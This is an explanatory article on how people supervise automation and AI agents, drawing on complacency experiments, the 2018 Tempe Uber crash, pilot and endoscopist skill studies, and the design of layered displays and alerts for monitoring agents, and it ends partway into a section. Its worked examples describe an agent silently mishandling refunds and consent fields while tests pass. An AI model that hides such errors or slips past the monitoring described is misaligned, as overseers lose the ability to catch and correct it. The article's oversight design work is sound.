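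The objection about the valve is partly right, since the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation. But supervisors also have to deal with faults in whatever the automation is working on, and the two can be hard to separate. In the analyst's case, the agent did not cause the mismatch between the two databases, but it handled the mismatch badly. The operators' own reports deserve some weight, since experts may notice strain that a crude performance measure misses, but self-ratings are unreliable, so they do not settle the question either.

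### What the dispute leaves standing

In the laboratory, people with little training often do worse after automation fails if it had been doing more of the work. The dispute does not affect that result. These experiments did not settle whether it also holds for professionals in complex work, which Wickens and colleagues called an open issue. The stronger claim that every increase in automation reduces awareness has not held up, and Endsley and Kaber's results already contradicted it.

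Like the nuclear crews, the analyst knows the work well, having dealt with sales data for years. But like the students, the analyst may have had almost no training in supervising this particular machine. The crews' procedure system followed steps written in advance, so a crew member could check its actions against them. The analyst has no such list to check against, because the agent plans its own 600 steps.

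Nobody has a good way to measure the degree of automation outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 study in which experts had classified six realistic plant scenarios by level of automation. They tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how often and for how long controllers, safety systems and automatic programs were active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. Counting an AI agent's steps or tool calls could have the same problem. An agent that takes 600 steps to apply a rule the analyst wrote may leave the analyst better informed than one that takes five steps but picks the rule itself.

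### Keeping people partly involved

An obvious remedy is to automate only part of the task. In the 1995 experiment, students who kept some control lost less awareness. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also supports this remedy, with results from a simulated combat flight. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and they tracked more accurately with either than when flying manually.

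But Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level of automation that gives people the benefits without the drawbacks. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. More specifically, they advised leaving people some of the deciding and acting. For AI agents, this suggests that it matters which decisions the supervisor keeps. Approving 50 routine file edits technically involves the analyst, but deciding what to do with unmatched records is more likely to make the analyst think about refunds.

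Operators can also choose the level of automation themselves, which is called adaptable automation. In one simulator experiment, this gave better performance than a fixed intermediate level under normal conditions, but there was still a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures well. This may be because operators who have become complacent are unlikely to choose to do more of the work themselves.

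In adaptive automation, the system controls when work returns to the operator. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested this on 14 professional air traffic controllers from Italy. Scalp electrodes recorded each controller's brain activity while a camera tracked their eyes. When these signals suggested that vigilance was falling, the system switched to a lower level of automation and the controller had to do some tasks by hand. Each controller worked through one realistic scenario with this system and one with automation fixed at its highest level.

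Long periods of high automation reduced the controllers' vigilance, and the adaptive system kept them more involved. The brain and eye measures, the controllers' performance and their own ratings were all consistent with this. Unlike most of the research described so far, the experiment tested professionals. It does not show that the sensors were necessary, because it did not compare the system with one that handed back the same amount of work on a fixed schedule. The brain measure is also weak evidence that the system worked, because the same measure controlled the changes in automation.

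A timetable would be much easier to apply to AI agents than a method that requires electrodes, which office workers are unlikely to wear. For example, an agent could pass every twentieth difficult record to the analyst and wait for a decision. It is unclear whether this would help an analyst who is in a meeting at the time.

### Monitoring experiments from 2026

Researchers have recently tried to separate the causes more precisely. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. They watched constantly fluctuating readings for altitude, speed, heading and wing flaps. Now and then the autopilot made a larger change that lasted three seconds, and the volunteers pressed a key to accept or reject it. A change was correct if it went in the same direction,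 up or down, as the previous larger change.

The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The experimenters made short waits the most common so that a change would not become more likely as a wait went on. Otherwise, people might have responded faster after a long wait because they expected a change. Participants responded more slowly after longer waits, which Ficarella and colleagues attribute to disengagement from the task. They distinguish this from the decline in vigilance over the whole session.

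The eye movements supported the distinction to some extent. People looked around less both after long waits and as the session wore on, but other measures, including blinking and how wide the eyes were open, differed between the two states. Eye measures also predicted how fast a person would respond better than chance, though a warning system would need to be more accurate than that. The analysis of response times excluded changes that people did not respond to at all, which are the ones a supervisor should worry about most.

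If people start to disengage within a minute and a half, an analyst can't be expected to follow a four-hour run closely. When an agent asks a question after two hours of silence, the analyst has probably forgotten the details and needs the context again. This loss of context is a bigger problem than a few seconds' delay in answering.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether touch could help people monitor autonomous vehicles. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They used screens, a vest that vibrated to show where the danger was, or both. Afterwards, they rated their awareness lower and their workload higher for the drone, which also faced hazards from above and below. The vest raised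 their awareness ratings without raising their workload ratings.

Oddly, this was true even with the screens switched off. People who could see none of the traffic rated their awareness higher than people watching it on camera. They may have located the approaching vehicles more easily, but they are very unlikely to have known more about the scene as a whole. The rating scale probably contributed to the higher ratings, because its overall score rises when people feel that a situation demands less attention. The experiment does suggest that an alert is more useful when it indicates where the trouble is. However, the simulator could supply that location, while an agent that has made a silent error can't, because it hasn't detected the error.

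### Short tasks, novices and staged failures

Experimenters need failures to happen often enough to study, which makes the failures unlike real ones. In an extreme example, *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity while people supervised a simulated aircraft that steered around obstacles. The aircraft chose the wrong direction 40% of the time, and after each choice the simulation froze until the participant had judged it right or wrong. This design suited a study of how the brain responds to a machine's errors, and it produced 120 errors per person. But a supervisor who expects an error every minute or so, and must judge every choice, has little chance to become complacent.

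In experiments on taking over from automation, people often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, once they know that the machine can fail. Most experiments give each participant more than one failure, because a single response per person is weak data. Averages over all the failures therefore probably understate how badly people handle the first.

In other ways, laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem. The students who take part learn the task that morning, have nothing at stake and cannot ask a colleague. Experimenters also tend to scatter failures at random, so participants cannot learn when to be careful. Real supervisors can sometimes learn this from experience. For example, an analyst who has seen an agent mishandle unmatched records may look for them in the next report, even if everything else went smoothly.

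These experiments are too short to test whether months of delegation make people worse at finding errors, because someone who learned a task an hour ago has no long-practised skill to lose. They also provide little evidence about fatigue over a working week.

The kind of failure matters most for AI agents. In the pooled analysis, takeover meant resuming a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely, so participants had to act, even if slowly. The analyst with the forecast faces something closer to a machine that gives bad advice and keeps running. The pooled analysis included such cases, but it counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with answers to direct questions. Its takeover figure is therefore weak evidence about silent errors. A closer test would give people finished work containing an error they had not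 been warned about, along with a trace too long to read in the time available.

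## Pilots, drivers and doctors working with automation

Pilots, test drivers and doctors know their work far better than students in a simulator, and they may supervise the same machine for years. They may still stop paying attention, lose track of what is going on, or lose the skill to take over. In one fatal crash of a self-driving test car, the driver was clearly not paying attention. Tests of airline pilots suggest that they keep their manual skills but struggle to keep track of a flight without the computer. Studies of whether doctors lose skill when they use AI have had mixed results.

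### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data and on video of the operator.

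| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held back braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
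| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer |

The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

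The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. A tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing on it required a response before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. That estimate may be slightly generous, because Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and even an attentive one might have waited to see whether the car would slow down.

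The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But the video doesn't show why she looked away. She may have trusted the car, been bored, or wanted to watch the show. There is no sign that she had lost the ability to take over. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the car warned her that the software was disengaging.

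Several of the failures were Uber's. The company had disabled the collision warning and automatic braking Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's own software would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, and its supervisors rarely watched the videos of the remaining operator.

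The detail most relevant to overseeing an AI agent is that the alert came from the same software that had misinterpreted the situation. By the time the software detected the danger, a warning was almost useless.

Accident reports are a biased sample, because investigators write them only when something has gone wrong. Uber's operators said they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving, but the report gives no count of how often an operator noticed one and took over, or how often the car handled one without intervention. The crash therefore shows that a supervisor can fail in this way, but not how often supervisors do. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, but that figure doesn't help much either, because the company usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators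 also know the outcome, which makes the important six seconds much easier to pick out than they were at the time.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The cameras can keep the driver's eyes on the road, but they cannot detect whether the driver understands what is happening.

### What airline pilots forget

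In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off parts of the automation and scored how well the pilots did without them.

The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. When they flew an arrival with neither, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away with partial automation. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only two of 32 without them. Bainbridge had expected manual control to deteriorate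 when operators only watch, but these results suggest that it deteriorates little if people once learned it thoroughly.

The pilots did worse at the mental side of flying. Without the computer that normally follows the route, they had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots knew how to work the equipment but lost track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

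The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made some of the instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the working altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. As in Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, the pilots' perception suffered less than their comprehension.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose navigation skills if they don't follow along while the automation flies. However, easily distracted pilots might make more errors anyway.

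A bigger weakness is that the researchers tested each pilot only once. They did not measure how well the same pilots had navigated by beacon earlier in their careers, so the decline is an inference. It fits an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got much worse. However, those people had stopped flying, whereas airline pilots still supervise the automation every working day. The pilots may also have done worse in the simulator than they would in service, because the researchers had told the copilot not to point out problems.

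If office work follows the same pattern, an analyst who has delegated for years will still know how to merge two tables but may lose the habit of asking what the unmatched rows are.

### Doctors after using AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the lining of the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least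 one adenoma, a common precancerous growth.

The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that any extra growths missed were mainly less serious ones.

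The design leaves other explanations open, most of which Budzyń and colleagues discuss themselves:

- The doctors were busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.
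- The patients were different people. The result survived adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.
- An unusually good three months tends to give way to more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest drop, 12.1 points.
- The doctors knew when the AI was off. They may have made less effort on those days without having lost any ability.

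Two further details make lost skill look less likely. After the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used it, compared with 28.4% before, without it. A heavier workload or a change in patients could easily lower detection rates both with and without AI, whereas lost skill would have to be large enough to cancel out the AI's help. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, so this is only a hint. The paper also argues that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. It uses this argument to play down other changes over the period, but the same reasoning counts equally against a rapid loss of skill caused by AI.

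The researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without AI to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that winter. Even careful statistical adjustment of a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects.

Even a real drop might not mean that the doctors had simply got worse. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. The study did not measure whether they had. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

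Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since looked for such a loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers took into account which doctor had done each examination. Neither group showed a significant loss or gain in skill. The trial cannot exclude a moderate loss, since the experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a fall to about 23%. It could also have missed a loss that affected only polyps under 5 mm.

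Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. For three years, they followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination units. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others did not change significantly.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients in the two groups may have differed. If the suggestion is right, an AI agent that flags dozens of minor formatting problems could likewise make its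 supervisor less likely to notice the missing refunds.

The Norwegian and Japanese results make it less likely that AI generally causes a drop as large as the Polish one. They offer only limited reassurance about AI agents, because the doctors still steered the camera and searched the bowel themselves in every examination. An analyst who delegates a whole forecast to an agent gets much less practice.

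### People who help driverless cars from a distance

The pilots and doctors were present throughout the task, unlike the analyst or the remote operator of a driverless car. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes the remote operator's job. A car that meets something it cannot interpret may stop safely and wait for help from a control centre.

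Some remote operators only give permission. For a shuttle service in Bryan, Texas, the operator authorizes a shuttle to restart after it stops for a pedestrian or an object. In a Nissan scheme, operators draw a path around an obstacle and the car follows it. Other remote operators may drive the car remotely themselves.

A single car may seldom need help. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 1.45 million miles in California and handed control to a trained human 110 times. More than half of these handovers involved perception problems, such as failing to detect an object correctly. At that rate of one handover every 13,182 miles, a fleet of 100 cars that each drove 130 miles a day would need a person about once a day, and the operator could not know in advance which car would need help.

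The operator has no memory of the journey, so they have to work out where the car is, why it stopped, what is around it and what other road users are about to do. They also have to work out how the car's software has classified the objects around it, which may differ from what the camera shows. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a trailer in the shape of a giant dog, which software may classify as an animal even though it is travelling at motorway speed. A person would see at once that it is a trailer, but might take longer to realize why the car had stopped.

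It is less clear how long a remote operator needs to understand the situation. Counts of handovers and their causes show only how often cars need human help. The Uber operator took control three seconds after an alert, but she was already in the car, on a route she knew, and taking the wheel doesn't require understanding what is wrong. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn the state of the plant. A remote operator probably needs something in between, depending on how complicated the scene is and whether the job is to approve a restart or to drive. The time needed is a good reason for the car to stop before requesting help, although stopping in a line of traffic can itself be a hazard.

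Stopping the car before requesting help only works when the software detects that help is needed. Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote operator waiting for an alert could not have prevented the crash. The agent that deleted the refunds never sent a request for help.

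## How a layered display is meant to keep a supervisor informed

When an agent does not ask for help, its supervisor can find a problem only by looking at what the agent has done. A 600-step trace contains nearly everything the supervisor needs, but it takes too long to read. The display's designer therefore has to choose what to show and how much of it to show by default.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

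A widely used guide to what to show comes from military robotics. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model known as SAT. It sorts the information a person needs about an agent into three levels:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its goal, its current state and the actions it proposes.
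- Level 2 is why: the agent's reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects: the likely results, the chance of success, and how uncertain these predictions are.

The levels mirror Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they cover only the agent, not the whole situation. Endsley's levels also build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects. They suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. That seems reasonable when a robot is choosing a route, but it would have served the analyst with the sales forecast poorly, because the agent's mistake was in its reason for deleting the rows.

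*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a display built on this model for a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its small panel is designed so that soldiers who may come under fire can read it at a glance. Icons show the robot's current goal, the main reason for that goal (such as saving time) and the predicted use of resources. A solid square beside the battery symbol means the robot will certainly lose one level of energy, and a faint square means it might lose another.

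Chen and colleagues intended layered displays to help people accept an agent's proposals when it is right and override them when it is wrong, not to make people trust agents more. A good display of an unreliable agent should therefore lower trust, so a supervisor's increased confidence after reading a display is not evidence that the display works.

### Levels of content and layers on demand

The SAT model specifies what information to provide, while layering determines how much of it is on the screen at once. The two are easy to confuse because designers often describe both as levels of detail. The robot's panel shows all three SAT levels in a single layer, with nothing to open. A status line with a raw log behind a button has two layers, but it may contain only level 1 information.

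Designers call opening layers on demand "progressive disclosure". Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, trace it to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and to early word processors, which hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. They applied the idea to explanations after building a program that rated the mood of people's writing. One user pressed a button to see how the program had calculated a rating, then wanted to press it again to learn more. The paper proposes, but does not test, a design in which each press reveals more: first a sentence about the method, then the words that counted most, then other words, and finally details of the data and the model.

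Cha and colleagues similarly recommended letting users of the robot's panel call up the underlying logic, because the icon for the main motive does not show how the robot weighed its goals against one another. In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) tested layers more directly by comparing explanations people requested as needed with explanations that came in a fixed order.

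Some tools for AI agents already have layers. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes DiLLS, which was built because developers found raw logs too long to use for diagnosing problems. DiLLS shows the overall plan and status first, and developers can then open specific actions and operations. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface with separate tabs for an activity feed, the time spent on each task and a full debugging log.

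Chen and colleagues warn that hiding details in layers of menus adds to workload, because the details disappear when the supervisor moves on, and the supervisor then has to remember them. If a supervisor needs to compare two values, the display should show them side by side.

### An example: moving a customer database

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to move 48,000 customer records to a new database. The old database records whether each customer agreed to receive marketing emails as "yes", "no", or blank if nobody asked. The new one accepts only "yes" or "no", and the agent changes 6,240 blanks to "yes". Every record arrives and every field is valid, so all the tests pass. On Monday the shop will send marketing emails to 6,240 people who never agreed to receive them.

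A layered display for this job might look like this, with the layers as rows and the SAT levels as columns.

| | What the agent is doing | Why | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overview** | All 48,000 records copied; the shop switches to the new database at 18:00 | Three assumptions made; the largest changes 6,240 marketing consents | No interruption to orders; the switch is hard to reverse once new orders arrive |
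| **Second layer** | Counts for every field before and after the move; "yes" to marketing rises from 61% to 74% | The reason for each assumption; the new database rejects blanks, so blank became "yes" | The effect of each change; 6,240 more people will receive the next marketing email |
| **Evidence** | The trace, the conversion code, and old and new records side by side | The instructions and documents behind each rule | Test results and the output of a trial run |

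The overview includes a little of each level, and the later layers add detail to all three. The line about assumptions matters most here because, without it, the overview would show that all the records had arrived and that the shop would switch at 18:00, which is accurate but would not reveal the error.

The supervisor sees the overview only when they look at it, so the display also needs alerts. Four events could trigger one:

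- The two databases contain different numbers of records.
- The share of any answer in a field changes by more than two percentage points.
- The agent is about to do something that nobody can undo, such as deleting the old database.
- The agent makes an assumption about consent, payment or identity that its instructions do not cover.

For the last two, the agent should also stop and wait for an answer. The consent error would not trigger the missing-records alert, but the jump from 61% to 74% would trigger the changed-answers alert. An ordinary program can make that comparison without interpreting consent, and the check works even if the agent never identifies its own assumption. In the Tempe crash, the alert instead depended on the same software that had misinterpreted the road scene.

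AgentGUI uses a second AI system, an "automated manager," to check the agent's work. It breaks the task into criteria, gathers evidence from the trace and the files, and judges whether the agent has met each one. It could catch the consent error if one of its criteria covered consent. If it checked only that every record was present and valid, it would approve the move.

### The trade-off between understanding and workload

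An overview could have more than three short entries, but each addition takes effort to read. A review by DST Group, an Australian defence research body, found that some transparency seemed to help operators while too much could make them perform worse. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, express the problem as a formula. The best explanation is the one that maximizes

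*I*(*Y*;*Z*) − β × *I*(*X*;*Z*)

- *X* is the full detail of whatever the display explains.
- *Y* is what the person needs to work out from that detail.
- *Z* is the simplified version that the person sees.
- *I*(*Y*;*Z*), called informativeness, is how much *Z* reveals about *Y*, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.
- *I*(*X*;*Z*), called complexity, is how much of the original detail *Z* keeps, also in bits.
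- β is the price of complexity. An extra bit of detail is worth including only if it adds more than β bits about *Y*.

An explanation should include only what helps the supervisor understand what matters, and it should include less when the supervisor has little attention to spare.

Suppose that equal numbers of customers come from each of four countries, and that the agent has converted half of each country's records wrongly. There are then eight equally common kinds of record. The supervisor needs to know only whether each record is right or wrong, and β is 0.5.

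| What the display shows for each record | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, and whether it is right | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Only whether it is right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the country | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best display leaves out the country. Showing only the country is worse than showing nothing, because it takes effort to read and does not help. If β were above 1, a blank screen would get the highest score, so the formula makes sense only if β reflects how valuable the information is as well as how busy the supervisor is.

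Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. They explained reward functions, which are rules that give an AI system points for reaching different states. In one task, *X* was a square's position on a five-by-five grid, *Y* was the points it was worth, and *Z* divided the grid into one to eight coloured regions. Some divisions followed the points, while others were just as complex but followed something irrelevant, such as a square's column. The researchers measured distortion instead of informativeness because distortion counts large errors as worse than small ones. Distortion is the average squared error in predicting the points from the region.

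Fifty-one people completed the grid task and 47 completed a similar task with colours. In both tasks, people were worse at ranking what the system valued when distortion was higher, and they reported more workload when complexity was higher. The link between complexity and workload was weaker. The correlation was 0.53 on one grid but only 0.23 on the other, and in the colour task the link was clear only after the researchers combined the data and allowed for differences between people. Distortion did not reliably predict how well people planned a route in the colour task, perhaps because the explanation and the route were on separate grids.

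The paper suggests that designers first decide how much workload is acceptable, then work out how complex an explanation that workload allows, and choose the least distorted explanation at that level of complexity. Designers can apply this rule twice in a layered display, with a strict workload limit for the overview and a looser one for the second layer.

The rule works only if the designer knows what *Y* is. Sanneman and colleagues gave their program the true reward function, and they acknowledge that explanations would be more distorted without it. In the customer database example, someone would have to realize beforehand that consent mattered. If the designer thinks the supervisor only needs to know whether every record arrived, the formula favours an overview that leaves consent out.

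### What the layers save and what they miss

Suppose, for illustration, that the overview takes 20 seconds to read, the second layer takes five minutes, and the supervisor opens the second layer for one task in ten. The average reading time per task is 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50 seconds, compared with 320 seconds if the supervisor always reads both layers. For 30 tasks a day, that is 25 minutes of reading instead of two hours and 40 minutes.

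This saves time without missing more errors only if the supervisor opens the right tenth. For the supervisor to catch an error this way, the overview must show some sign of it, and the supervisor must then open the second layer and recognize the error there. The chance of catching it is the product of the chances of these three steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened.

| | Overview shows a sign | Supervisor opens the detail | Supervisor recognizes the error | Errors caught |
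|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Perfect recognition | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Better overview | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58% |

Each step looks fairly reliable, but together they miss two-thirds of the errors. Training the supervisor to recognize every error in the second layer helps less than improving the overview. If the overview shows signs of only half the errors, even a perfect supervisor who relies on it will miss the other half.

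Combining the time and detection figures gives an estimate of how long it takes to catch each extra error. Suppose five tasks in 100 contain an error. At the starting point, the supervisor opens the second layer for ten tasks, two of which contain an error, and catches 1.6 errors on average. Reading both layers every time would catch four of the five but take seven and a half hours longer, or just over three hours for each extra error caught. That time would be worth spending to catch an error that sends unwanted email to thousands of people, but not a misspelt column heading. The estimate overstates the benefit of constant reading, because few people would read the hundredth report as carefully as the first.

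### Knowing when to ask

The main difficulty with explanations on demand is that people usually have to suspect something before they ask for one. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, Miyake and Norman (1978) found that novice learners asked more questions when the material was easy, while those who knew more asked more when it was hard. Someone who knows too little cannot tell what is missing. An agent's supervisor may know the business well but very little about a given run, and so have trouble knowing what to ask.

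Springer and Whittaker concluded that users form a simple theory of how a system works and examine it closely only when something contradicts their expectations. This suits a layered display when an error produces a surprising result. But if the result looks normal, the supervisor has no reason to open the layer that would reveal the error. Explanations on demand may therefore work worst for these silent errors, which are the ones supervisors most need help finding.

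Designers can use alerts, among other methods, to direct the supervisor's attention. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes agents whose internal state is available to people from agents that also direct people to what matters. A complete trace only makes the internal state available. Alerts can direct attention, but only to problems that a rule or program can detect.

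Another reply is to highlight the agent's assumptions, so that the supervisor can question them without thinking of them first. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. For the customer database, a line reading "treated blank as yes" would probably be enough for anyone who knows what a blank means. The agent may not list it, though, if it treats "yes" as the obvious default. A list of 60 assumptions would also be little easier to review than a log.

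Designers can also display the agent's uncertainty, though this doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong. Cha and colleagues describe an interface for planning the movements of military drones and other vehicles that showed what the agent was unsure about and what it had assumed as a result. They report that marking an outcome as uncertain was useful even without a number, especially when the display gave the reason (such as an unknown road condition), although displaying uncertainty has had mixed results overall. Numbers are easy to misread. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small even though the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. If those were the chances that the agent had converted a customer's record correctly, the shop could expect 2,400 wrong records at 95% and 480 at 99%.

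An overview that flags anything slightly unusual could show a sign of nearly every error, but it would also raise many false alarms. Suppose a display flags 90% of tasks with an error and 10% of tasks without one. If 5% of tasks contain an error, 100 tasks produce 14 alerts on average, about a third of them real. If the agent improves until only 0.5% of tasks contain an error, 1,000 tasks produce 104 alerts, of which only four or five are real. The supervisor then has much less reason to believe any one alert, even though the display still flags the same percentages of tasks with and without errors.

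Chen and colleagues note that people stop using automation when it gives too many false alarms. In the detection example, a better overview raised the share of errors caught from 32% to 58%, assuming the supervisor still opened the detail for 80% of the errors that showed a sign. If false alarms reduced that 80% to less than about 44%, the supervisor would catch fewer errors than with the original overview.

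Making the alerts less sensitive creates a different problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance (acting when an alert appears) from reliance (taking no precautions when none does). A supervisor who has learned that alerts are usually right may take their absence to mean that everything is fine. The alerts would then make it harder to catch errors that don't trigger one.

Supervisors can also open the second layer for a few randomly chosen tasks, even when nothing looks wrong. If they did this for 5% of tasks and recognized 80% of the errors they saw, they would catch only 4% of the errors that don't show in the overview. But over time they would learn roughly how often such errors occur and whether the overview keeps leaving out the same kind of information.

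The supervisor can also give the agent information before it starts. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the SAT model to two-way communication, in which the person and the agent share their goals and reasoning with each other. If the supervisor says beforehand that the consent field matters and that a blank means nobody asked, the agent can put every change to that field in the overview. This helps with the problem of choosing *Y*, but only for what the supervisor thinks to mention.

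## Experiments with displays that show what automation is doing

Researchers were testing displays like these on drones, ships and power plants well before there were AI agents to supervise. Most of their experiments compare a display that shows more about the automation with one that shows less. This tests whether the extra information helps, but not whether people would open it at the right moment, because few experiments let participants make that choice.

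### Seventeen studies of showing more

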